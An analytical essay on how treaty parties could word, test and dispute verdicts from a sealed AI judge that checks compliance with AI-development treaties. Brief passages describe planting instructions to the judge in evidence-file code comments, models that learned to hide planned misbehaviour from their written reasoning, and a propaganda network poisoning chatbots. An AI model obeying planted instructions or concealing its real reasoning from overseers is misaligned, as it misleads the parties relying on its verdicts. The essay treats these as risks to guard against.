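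Under the hybrid version, low-level software is not on the list in (a), so the verdict depends on whether the type of work fits the declared purpose. It does not fit, because the tests include a backward pass, which a company needs to train a model but not to run a finished one.

The company might reply that it retrains the assistant every month. The judge could check this in the logs and then compare the compute saved with the compute the tests used. If each retraining takes 50 hours on one H100, a 12 percent saving is 6 hours a month. The tests used about 280 hours, so retraining alone would take almost four years to save that much. Savings from running the assistant could make up the difference, so the parties would need to agree on how to count them or leave that comparison to people.

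The company could also comply by removing the backward pass from the tests. The agent would then improve only the forward pass, which accounts for about a third of the operations in training. Training would still benefit somewhat, but a clause that prohibited even that would also prohibit most work on running existing models more efficiently.

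## Writing the question and testing its wording

Once the parties have chosen their criteria, they must write the exact text the judge will receive. They can't tell whether the text is clear just by reading it carefully. In a large experiment reported in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues found that people who read a contract tend to overestimate how many others would agree with their interpretation. So two delegations may each think a sentence's meaning is obvious and still understand it differently.

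The parties can find such differences by trying the wording on test cases before anyone's compliance depends on it. One possible procedure has seven steps.

1. Define every term that could decide a case.
2. List the documents the judge may use, and state which one prevails if two conflict.
3. List the permitted answers and state what each one means.
4. Have each party write borderline cases with invented evidence files, and record the answer it expects for each.
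5. Run the question on every case many times, with several models and more than one question format.
6. Revise the wording and test it on cases the drafters haven't seen.
7. Freeze the text, the judge and its settings before ratification.

If the parties expect different answers to a borderline case, they disagree about the treaty itself, and rewording the question won't help until they settle that disagreement. A party that spots a loophole has a reason not to submit it as a test case, so each side should have a team that searches the draft for ways the other side could get around it.

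*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a prompt for GPT-5.2 that could be adapted for a sealed judge. It instructs the model to match the facts of a case to each element of a legal provision and mark unsupported elements before it answers. The inspected party writes much of the evidence file, so it could hide an instruction to the judge in a code comment. A version of the prompt for hostile inputs also instructs the model to separate the facts from any planted instructions.

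### Wording that leads to disputes

Prediction markets are a good place to study unclear questions, because people bet money on the answers and someone later has to decide which answer is right. In 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and trousers that several news outlets called a suit. The market's rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting and did not define "suit". After a dispute, the market settled on "no".

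*Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a study in the newsletter Free Systems, uses this case as an example. It covers 10,000 sets of rules from Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi. GPT-4.1 scored each set from 0 (clear) to 3 (severely ambiguous) on ten dimensions, such as whether the rules identify a source for the answer. A statistical model then used the ten scores to predict which contracts users had disputed. Given a disputed and an undisputed contract, it picked the disputed one about three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing. Contracts with the worst grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those with the best.

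Three faults predicted disputes best: a vague core question, uncertainty about which person or thing counts, and no identified source for the answer. These faults may not all cause disputes, since an event that is hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for. GPT-4.1's training data may also have included information about some of the disputes, so the researchers plan to repeat the test on contracts not yet settled.

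The researchers had two problems with their scoring prompt that are relevant to treaty drafters. When the prompt listed institutions that would count as good sources, the model focused on those and failed to recognise similar institutions in other fields. Examples attached to a treaty definition could narrow it in the same way, so the parties should test the definition on cases unlike the examples. The model was also too lenient when a contract allowed several ways to decide the answer. The researchers corrected this by having it grade the weakest one. If a treaty lets the judge rely on either complete training logs or a developer's summary of them, the parties should assume the developer will submit the summary.

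### Measuring disagreement

If several models read the same question and the same file, their disagreement indicates how much room the wording leaves for interpretation. One measure is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of readers who give answer i. With five readers and two permitted answers, the entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

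The phrase "networked to perform workloads together" in the MIRI draft can decide whether small groups of chips at two sites count as one cluster. Suppose the parties agree on the right answers to four borderline cases, then test three wordings on five models. The first repeats the phrase from the draft. The second asks whether the same job number appears in both sites' logs. The third asks whether chips at both sites did part of the training for the same set of weights. The table shows invented results, with the number of models answering yes first.

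| Case | Agreed answer | Phrase from the draft | Same job number | Same set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sites train one model, exchange updates hourly and log two separate jobs | Yes | 5–0 | 0–5 | 5–0 |
| Each site runs a copy of a finished model for a shared website | No | 3–2 | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| One site trains a model, then the other continues the training | Yes | 1–4 | 0–5 | 5–0 |
| The sites train copies of one model separately, then average the weights | Yes | 2–3 | 0–5 | 4–1 |
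| Average entropy | | 0.67 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Cases where the majority is right | | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The models all agree on the question about job numbers, but the majority answer is wrong in three of the four cases. The question about weights is the best of the three, even though one model gives a different answer from the others in one case. It doesn't cover a finished model that runs partly at each site, so the parties would need another question for that.

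Agreement is useful for finding unclear wording, but the parties also have to compare the judge's answers with the answers they agreed on. The test set also needs a balance of answers. If 95 of 100 treaty test cases were compliant, a judge that always answered "compliant" would score 95 percent. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examined GPT-5.4 on freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model went through the steps of the court's legal test in most cases, but its accuracy reflected the more common outcome rather than a sound application of the test.

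### What the entropy study found

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement over 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models. One rule requires a response to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families read each one and decided whether the response complied with a given rule.

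The researchers first tried all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, then tested the five with the highest entropy on 5,000. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring responses to recognise a right to universal equality, the models failed to agree in 94 percent of conversations.

He and colleagues then wrote twelve instructions telling the models how to read the rules. They based these on principles American courts use to interpret statutes, such as following the ordinary meaning of the words or the purpose of the rule. An instruction to treat any list in a rule as complete cut the average entropy of the equality rule from 0.81 to 0.55, and the entropy of a rule about preferring human control from 0.64 to 0.43. But an instruction not to stretch the human-control rule to cases it doesn't mention raised its entropy slightly,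 to 0.67.

Without any instruction, all five models tended toward broad readings, though this varied from rule to rule. A treaty judge with the same tendency might, without one, find violations that a literal reader would not, so the parties should write an instruction for each question and test the two together.

### When a clearer rule is a different rule

The researchers also tried to reduce disagreement by rewriting rules. They used a different group of five rules and replaced the panel with a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which read each rule under each of the twelve instructions. A smaller model proposed revisions. In one method, it received conversations that had caused disagreement and wrote ten revisions per round, and the revision with the lowest entropy went into the next round. In the other, reinforcement learning rewarded it for reducing disagreement and for staying close to the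 original text. The table shows the best revisions that most human reviewers judged to have kept the original meaning, with their average entropy on the 5,000 conversations.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and related rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
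| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

With twelve readings, the smallest possible disagreement is eleven to one, which has an entropy of 0.41. An average of 0.027 therefore means that at most 6.5 percent of the conversations had any disagreement. For the privacy rule, the maximum is 23 percent. These results measure how consistently one model read the revised rules under different instructions, but not whether five different models would agree on them.

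The original rule on torture required a response to oppose torture, while the revised rule only requires it to avoid endorsing torture. (The paper's discussion describes the change in reverse, but its lists of original and revised rules show this direction.) A literal reader could say that a cake recipe breaks the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but the recipe clearly complies with the revised one. Many everyday conversations have nothing to do with torture, so the revision probably explains much of the fall in entropy.

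A similar revision could greatly weaken a treaty clause. Suppose a clause requires each state to oppose prohibited training by companies on its territory, and the drafters replace this with a ban on promoting such training, which is easier to judge. A state that knows about a prohibited run and does nothing would violate the original clause but comply with the new one.

Seven people compared the original and revised rules, and most thought the revision on torture mostly preserved the meaning. People may therefore miss such a change if they only read the two versions side by side. The parties should also run both versions on cases in which a state or company does nothing, and check every case where the two versions give different answers.

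Automatic revision can also fit the wording too closely to the examples. One revision of the rule on long-term risks required every response to include an original song or rhyme that promotes positive behaviour. The drafters should therefore test each revision on new cases, and people should approve the final text.

### How the format changes the answer

Rewording a question can change the answer even if the meaning stays the same. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 scenarios about insurance contracts. In each, a model had to decide whether the policy covered a loss, based on how ordinary English speakers would understand a key term. The researchers asked about every scenario in nine formats. They reversed the order of "yes" and "no", turned the question into a multiple choice, added "not", or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed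 with a statement.

A consistent reader would reach the same conclusion in all nine formats, but this happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. The share of scenarios in which the instruction-tuned Llama-70B concluded that the policy covered the loss shifted by 46 percentage points when the question changed from "do you agree that the customer is covered" to "do you agree that the customer is not covered". Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios in the basic yes/no format.

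The basic yes/no question was the most reliable. Its answer differed from a model's majority answer in 188 of the 2,070 combinations, compared with 1,256 for "do you disagree". A verdict question should therefore ask directly about a positive fact, such as "Did the total exceed the limit?" Without a rule like this, a negotiator who had tested several formats could press for the one that favours their side.

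Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of about 30 people per scenario. GPT-4 did best, and its probabilities for "covered" and "not covered" predicted the majority's view in 83 percent of scenarios, but only with a cut-off chosen using the human answers. Always predicting "covered" would have been right in 61 percent. In one scenario, an artist filled a bathtub with paint, which leaked and damaged her home. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", while only 17 percent of people thought the policy applied.

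Most of these models were small, and all are now old. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and others tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios. With reasoning on, GPT-5 was fairly consistent across formats, but its answers still did not match people's well.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) is more optimistic. It found that models' answers converged across model families, settings and prompts, while people disagreed much more. It also cites results in which GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the average human answer by 20 to 24 percentage points, compared with 21 to 23 points for a typical individual. On those questions, a model was about as good a guide to average opinion as one randomly chosen person.

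The format problem will probably be smaller in newer models, but the parties should still test for it with the judge they choose. Whether the judge reads words as ordinary readers do matters less for a treaty than for an insurance contract, because the parties can define "cluster" in a way no ordinary speaker would, and the judge then has to follow their definition. Its answers on borderline cases should match the ones the parties agreed on.

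### The "undetermined" answer

Some borderline cases should have "undetermined" as their agreed answer, to test whether the judge gives that answer when it should. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, point out that language models tend to answer legal questions with the same confidence whether the law is settled or disputed. They cite an evaluation in which 20 leading models often failed to decline unanswerable questions.

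Nanda and colleagues propose that legal AI systems should be capable of "formal irresolution", which means reporting that the law itself doesn't settle a question. This differs from a model's lack of knowledge, which more data could fix. If two treaties impose incompatible duties on the same activity, a better model will not make them compatible. Choosing between the duties is an act of interpretation, which Nanda and colleagues believe should remain with people.

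Nanda and colleagues give an example involving three treaties on marine biodiversity. A research group collects genetic material in a coastal state's waters and on the high seas, using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. One treaty requires sharing the benefits with the community but does not apply to material from the high seas. Another covers the high seas but doesn't settle how its rules relate to those on traditional knowledge. Nanda and colleagues want a system to give a definite answer where the treaties agree, set out the competing duties where they conflict, and warn when it may have missed something. In an earlier experiment, the best of four models found only 53 percent of the treaty provisions relevant to a set of 15 questions.

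A sealed judge can't release an explanation of competing duties, but its permitted answers could separate two causes of an undetermined verdict. "Undetermined: evidence" would mean that the file lacks the facts needed to decide. "Undetermined: rule" would mean that the facts are clear but the treaty doesn't settle whether they amount to a violation. With four permitted answers instead of three, a verdict could reveal up to 2 bits instead of 1.6. This small increase is worth accepting to learn whether to ask for more records or clarify the treaty.

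The inspected party can exploit an "undetermined" answer by leaving out incriminating records. Suppose it has broken a rule, and a complete file would give the judge a 90 percent chance of finding the violation. If an incomplete file always leads to "undetermined", and that answer has no consequences, the party is better off submitting an incomplete file. A penalty for "undetermined" would not deter this if it were less than 90 percent of the penalty for a violation.

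But an honest developer can also lose a log when a disk fails, and treating every gap as a violation would punish that developer too. The parties could reduce the problem by listing the records every file must contain and having a program check for them before the judge starts. If a record is missing, the inspected party would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to supply it or an agreed substitute. If the gap remained after that, human inspectors would examine it. A developer should not be able to avoid inspection by losing the same kind of record every year.

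If every undetermined verdict gives inspectors access to the site, the inspecting party can also gain from vague questions that honest developers often cannot satisfy. The treaty parties should therefore limit an inspection after "undetermined: evidence" to the missing facts. "Undetermined: rule" should lead to talks about the clause, not an inspection, because more evidence would not help.

### Treaties in two languages

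A treaty between the United States and China would probably have English and Chinese texts with equal authority. Under Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, both texts are equally authoritative unless the parties agree that one prevails, and interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in each. If the usual methods of interpretation leave a difference, interpreters must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, considering the treaty's object and purpose.

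This rule requires judgment. In the LaGrand case of 2001, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether states must obey its interim orders. The French text of its statute used *doivent* ("must") for these measures, while the English text used "ought". The court ruled that the orders were binding, because it could not do its job if states were free to ignore them. A sealed judge could be told to reason the same way, but different models might reconcile the texts differently.

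Even an accurate translation can change a judge's answer. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A judge reading the MIRI draft in Chinese might apply its exception for safety evaluations to a run that tests how well a model resists hackers, while a judge reading it in English might not. The parties could avoid this by listing the permitted types of evaluation in both languages.

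The studies of wording provide little evidence about whether models would judge the same case differently in English and Chinese. He and colleagues used only English conversations, and Purushothama and colleagues asked how English speakers would understand a term. The parties would have to test this themselves.

Testers should vary the language of the question and the language of the evidence separately, because a judge might understand a question in Chinese but misread Chinese engineering notes. Using two languages gives four combinations, so testing 40 borderline cases 60 times per combination would take 9,600 runs. Even if the judge gave the agreed answer in all 60 runs of one case, its error rate for that case could still be as high as 5 percent.

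For real verdicts, the judge could answer the question in both languages and return "undetermined: rule" if the answers differ. Article 33 also allows the parties to agree that one language prevails for the verdict questions, while the rest of the treaty keeps two equal texts. That would be simpler, but it could favor the side whose language they choose. Differences in translation matter less for formal criteria, since 10²⁴ is the same number in both languages, although the definition of a training run still needs translating.

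### Freezing the question

Once the judge gives the agreed answers on new cases, the parties should freeze everything that could affect a verdict, including the question in each language, the definitions, the instruction on how to read them, the order of the evidence, the number of runs, and the judge's weights and settings. They can publish a hash of the whole package. If they replace the judge or reword a definition, they should repeat all the tests, because a change that fixes one case may alter the answer to another.

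They should do this before ratification, so that legislators can see how the treaty would apply to specific cases. Borderline cases are also easier to agree on while they are hypothetical than after a company has spent a billion dollars on a run that depends on the answer.

Testing the questions this early could make a treaty harder to conclude. He and colleagues note that ambiguous wording can help drafters reach agreement, because each can support the text while reading it their own way. Testing borderline cases would expose those differences while either side could still walk away. The parties might then keep an ambiguous clause as a political commitment and leave it off the list of verdict questions.

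## Handling disputes over a verdict

Even a well-tested question will sometimes produce a verdict that one side rejects. That side may think the judge got the facts wrong or misread the treaty. The parties need to know which, because more evidence can settle a dispute about facts but not one about what a clause means.

### Facts and meaning

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest the missile could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that violated the ban, and later identified it as the 9M729. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was 480 kilometres, so the two governments disagreed about the facts and not the rule.

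American officials said Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. They published little of their supporting intelligence. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign military officers, but the Americans stayed away, arguing that a display could not show how far the missile flew. The United States left the treaty that August. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either, as Scher and colleagues note.

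A sealed judge could have calculated the missile's range from Russia's design drawings and flight data without showing them to anyone. The Americans would still have wanted proof that the drawings matched the deployed missiles.

The 1980s dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was about the meaning of its words, so better measurements would not have helped. The 1972 treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying space-based defences against ballistic missiles. It described missile defences as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which was researching space-based lasers, argued that these words limited the ban on development and testing to the technology of 1972. On the older reading, the words only described what existed at the time, so the ban covered lasers too.

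The Soviet government rejected the new reading, as did most of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty. Senator Sam Nunn studied the secret negotiating record and concluded in 1987 that it did not support the administration's reading. Congress then withheld money for tests that the older reading prohibited, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993.

The parties can find out whether their dispute is about meaning or facts by asking the sealed judge the question twice, once under each side's written reading. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, the run is above the MIRI draft's post-training limit if every attempt counts, but not if only the weight updates count. The different answers would show that the dispute is about meaning. If both answers were "above", the choice of reading would not matter and the developer could only contest the facts.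 However, the inspecting party also learns from the different answers that generating attempts pushed this developer over the limit.

### Reasons that contain the secrets

A sealed judge can't freely publish its reasons as a court does, because they might reveal the training method that broke the rule or include the code. Removing the secrets from the text is unreliable, and even the full system built by Duddu and He had some leaks.

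The inspected party already knows its own secrets, so it could usually read the reasons for a verdict against it, except when the file also contains someone else's material, such as secret test tasks or a rival's output logs. Reading the reasons would also help it learn how to present its next file. The inspecting party is in a worse position when the judge clears a rival, because it can't see why. It has to accept the verdict or challenge it without knowing what was in the file.

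The reasons an AI judge gives for a verdict might not be the real ones. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that refuse instructions from their own government if carrying them out would break a treaty. It reviews experiments in which models' written reasoning contained misleading justifications. In some, developers had penalised models for openly planning to misbehave, and the models learned to leave the plans out of their written reasoning. The article suggests that governments may not need faithful explanations if they can test an agent until they agree that its treaty interpretations are acceptable, since nobody can read a human judge's mind either. That is a fair argument for choosing a judge, but such tests don't give the losing side a way to check a particular verdict.

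### Checking a verdict without opening the file

The simplest check is to rerun the frozen judge on the same file. The hardware Duddu and He describe signs a fingerprint of the code together with a random number chosen by whoever requests the proof, so nobody can pass off an old proof as a new one. If the answer is the same, the rerun reveals almost nothing. A rerun can expose a swapped model, an altered file or an unlucky random answer, but it will repeat any mistake caused by the wording or by the judge's training. A party that has practised against the judge will probably pass again. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and China might not accept Duddu and He's examples, Intel and Nvidia, because both are American.

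If the losing party distrusts the model itself, it could choose a second judge to examine the file behind the same seal. This reveals at most one more answer from the permitted list. The party should have to choose from models that both sides have already tested, because an untested one might favour its owner or use its answer to signal something else about the file. Even a tested model may favour one side. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that an unclear clause can have one best reading and several defensible ones, and that government lawyers often choose a defensible reading that suits their client. A government would have the same motive to choose a model that suits it. If the two judges disagree, the result should be "undetermined". Both judges could still make the same mistake and agree on a wrong answer.

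When a dispute is about meaning, the parties can ask the judge the same question about an invented case. They could write a file about an imaginary developer, using the figures from the reinforcement-learning example. An answer of "above" would show that the judge counts every attempt. Because the file contains no secrets, the judge could release its full reasoning for both sides to debate.

The choice of case can still reveal information. A developer that asks for a case about discarded attempts is probably using them, so the parties might mix it with nine cases on other topics. The inspecting party also can't tell whether the real file contains some detail that would change the answer. It could have the judge confirm that the two files match on a list of relevant points, but this check would miss any relevant point left off the list.

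Some disputes need a person to read the file. Daley suggests that a cleared or jointly trusted panel could run sensitive tests of verification methods and publish its conclusions and their uncertainty, but not the methods. A similar panel could review a verdict. It might have one engineer from each side and one from a neutral country, who would read only the disputed passages, at the inspected party's premises and without taking notes.

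But people remember what they read, so using a panel gives up part of the protection that justified a sealed judge. Choosing the passages is also difficult, because the inspected party could leave out the damaging ones, and the judge might select those that support its stated reasons rather than the ones that led to its verdict. And as Daley acknowledges, a panel can't give the parties shared assurance if they don't trust it.

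To avoid arguing about the same clause twice, the parties could publish each agreed reading with an invented case that illustrates it, and add both to the judge's instructions. Publishing a reading the week after a dispute would hint at what the developer had been doing, so the parties could release several together once or twice a year. For fairness, a new reading should apply only to runs that start after it is published. Publishing readings doesn't resolve disputes about facts, and the side that benefits from the current reading must agree to the new one.

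### The MIRI draft's dispute article

Article XI of the MIRI draft gives a party accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify the situation. Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, shortening its ten-day deadline for a reply because AI moves faster. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council. The council can have the technical body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If it finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend military and other "Protective Actions".

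A closed technical session would suit a panel's review of a verdict, except that the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. The American government would therefore have immediate access to a Chinese company's file. To prevent this, the parties would need to write an exception or keep the panel outside the technical body.

The council would also struggle to rule against the United States or China, because each has a veto. Both countries must also approve any challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at another party's request. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The earlier draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a council of 15 that can approve inspections and find violations by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security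 Council have seats but no veto. That would make a finding against a great power possible, though it might also make these countries less willing to join.

Article XII allows a state to take Protective Actions, including sabotage and military strikes, if it has "credible evidence" of a serious violation. The council reviews the action, but the draft doesn't require its approval beforehand. A state might claim that a sealed judge's verdict is credible evidence, so it matters how often such verdicts would be wrong.

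### How many accusations would be correct

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts and two of the cases are real violations. It detects 90 percent of violations and wrongly accuses 1 percent of the parties that complied. To keep the arithmetic simple, it never answers "undetermined". On average, it makes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 correct accusations and 998 × 0.01 = 9.98 false ones. The share of accusations that are correct is

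1.8 / (1.8 + 9.98) ≈ 15 percent.

The judge is right in about 99 percent of cases, but most of its findings of a violation are wrong because violations are so rare. For the same reason, only about one in 5,000 of its "compliant" verdicts is wrong. The table shows how these results depend on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
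| None | 1.8 | 10.0 | 15% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1 percent | 1.8 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 20 real violations instead of 2 | 18.0 | 9.8 | 65% |
| A second judge must agree, and its errors are independent | 1.6 | 0.1 | 94% |
| A second judge must agree, but repeats half the false alarms | 1.6 | 5.0 | 25% |

A second judge helps far more if it makes different mistakes from the first, although requiring both to agree on a violation means missing more of them. The parties would have to measure how often the two judges fail on the same cases.

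As with capability tests, the parties would need to run the judge on about 3,000 compliant cases without a false accusation to show that its false accusation rate is below 0.1 percent. Those cases would need to resemble real evidence files, which the testers can't see.

### Inquiry or automatic consequences

If sanctions followed automatically from a verdict, the judge in the first row would punish about 5.5 honest parties for every violator. An inquiry before any sanction can remove most of the false accusations. If it confirms 90 percent of the real violations and clears 95 percent of the parties falsely accused, about 76 percent of the remaining accusations are correct. The number of inquiries would be manageable, since the judge makes only about 12 accusations in 1,000 verdicts. Even if all 12 concerned one country in one year, they would fit within the MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge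 inspections.

The argument for automatic consequences is that a violator benefits from the time an inquiry takes. Daley warns that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied. The draft allows five days for a reply, in which 1,024 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could perform another 1.75 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the draft permits for an entire post-training run. An automatic response also can't be vetoed, and it spares small states from having to accuse a powerful one. The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile shows how long the alternative can take. The INF Treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving it, and Russia kept the missile.

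The best response to a verdict depends on how much harm it would do if the accusation were false. If the verdict has a 15 percent chance of being right, a response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about 5.5 times as much harm in a real case as it does in a false one. Pausing the 1,024 chips for five days loses about 123,000 chip-hours, worth roughly $250,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. An automatic pause, with a ban on copying the weights, could easily meet that test. Sanctions on a whole country, and especially an airstrike, need much stronger evidence. The treaty should state that a verdict alone can trigger a short pause and an inquiry, but does not count as "credible evidence" for Protective Actions.

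Daley likewise favours a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as more inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. A pause during an inquiry would still need a time limit, because otherwise a rival could hold up honest developers by prolonging each inquiry.

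### The Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation

When an inquiry finds that the facts are clear but the clause is ambiguous, the parties have to interpret the treaty, and the Vienna Convention sets out how. The United States has never ratified the convention, but *Treaty-Following AI* notes that the State Department has described it as codifying customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

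Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter reads the terms in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any agreements the parties made about the treaty when they concluded it. The interpreter also considers later agreements about the treaty's meaning, later practice that shows the parties agree on a reading, and other relevant rules of international law. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one. Article 32 allows the interpreter to use negotiating records to confirm a reading, or to find one if Article 31 leaves the meaning unclear or leads to an absurd result.

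These sources can support conflicting readings. In the dispute over missile defence, the Reagan administration relied on the phrase "currently consisting of" and the negotiating record, while its opponents relied on the treaty's purpose and what American officials had told the Senate when it approved the treaty. The Vienna Convention gives no formula for weighing the sources, so applying it requires judgment.

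A sealed judge can consider later practice only if the parties put it in the file or the judge's instructions. The judge's own verdicts would add very little evidence of that practice. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the recorded decisions of AI agents, perhaps hundreds of thousands per agent each year, could serve as evidence of state practice, but describes this as likely to be contentious. The argument is even weaker for a sealed judge's verdicts, because governments can't show agreement with reasoning they have never seen. A published record of interpretations the parties have agreed on would have a much firmer legal basis, because it would be a later agreement between them.

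The "other relevant rules" could include a vast number of treaties and court decisions. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends reducing the need for these by settling likely gaps and conflicts in the treaty text. For a sealed judge, the parties could also list every outside rule it may use. The convention allows this because its rules of interpretation are defaults that a treaty can replace.

### When a new model replaces the judge

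The parties will eventually want a newer model as the judge, and it may interpret the treaty differently. If the old judge counted only weight updates and the new one also counts discarded attempts, a developer that repeated last year's approved run would now be in violation.

The new judge's reading has no special authority under the Vienna Convention, since a model is not a party and its output is not an agreement between states. The parties should state that accepting the new model does not mean accepting its readings, because it might otherwise look that way. They should also keep old verdicts final unless new evidence shows that the file was false.

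Before switching to a new judge, the parties should test it on every case in the public record. Even if the old and new judges agreed on 300 such cases, they could still differ on about 1 percent of future ones. A better test would use real files from past verdicts. Inspected parties could keep those files themselves, and the hashes from the original verdicts would show whether anyone had altered them. Both judges would examine the files, and the sealed environment would release only the number of answers that differed.

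For the first year or so, both judges could rule on every new case. If they disagreed, the verdict would be "undetermined", and the parties could use invented cases to find out whether the judges differed over the facts or the meaning of the clause. A developer that had relied on the old reading would be safe until the parties agreed on a new one. But the old judge's mistakes would continue to block correct accusations during the overlap.

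### Who would let AI interpret treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* makes the fullest case for letting AI interpret treaties. It points out that the Vienna Convention sets rules for interpretation without specifying who may interpret, so the Convention does not expressly exclude AI. The article also argues that even if a machine cannot act "in good faith", this would only make some of the rules harder for an AI to apply.

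However, the article defends only a limited role, in which an agent would interpret a treaty to control its own behaviour and its reading would not bind other states or decide a case in court. The article argues that today's agents are too brittle for even this role and that final authority should remain with independent human experts. A sealed judge rules on someone else's conduct, so its verdicts would need a clearer legal basis. The parties could provide one by agreeing in the treaty what effect a verdict has and who may overrule it.

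*Treaty-Following AI* quotes a warning from the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis that how a model interprets international law may depend more on the volume of data than on where it came from. Governments would then have a reason to flood the internet with their preferred readings. The article cites the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day in an apparent attempt to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least 33 percent of the time. Limiting the judge to authenticated documents would help, but it would not remove a bias the model had already acquired in training. Deeks has also suggested that models could map how treaties interact, which would help drafters find conflicts before they sign.

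Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues against using AI as an arbiter. It responds to President Trump's September 2025 announcement that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. The article proposes using AI to compare reports, find gaps and flag unusual purchases for human analysts. It argues that governments are unlikely to accept "black box" judgments, so the system should give them "clear caveats, not verdicts". A state would receive notice of a concern, with explicit reasons, and have time to reply in writing. If questions remained, the states would consult under Article V of the convention.

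A sealed judge could fit into most of that procedure, since a verdict can start an inquiry just as a flag can. The difficulty is the requirement for explicit reasons. The parties can publish the program that checks a formal criterion, so the accused party can run it on its own file and see exactly where the file failed. When a criterion requires judgment, the accused party may get to read the judge's reasons, but nobody can be sure that those reasons explain the verdict. The Georgetown objection is therefore much stronger against verdicts that depend on a model's interpretation.

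The Georgetown article also warns that AI may flag the most transparent states too often. Of the 113 states that submitted reports under the biological weapons convention, 74 restricted access to them, so a system trained on public data would mostly scrutinise the other 39. A sealed judge reads confidential files, which should reduce this bias. It could still treat careful record-keepers unfairly, because a developer that logs every experiment gives the judge more chances to find something that looks like a violation. The parties could check for this by giving the judge sparse and then detailed records of the same compliant case, and comparing how often it makes a false accusation.
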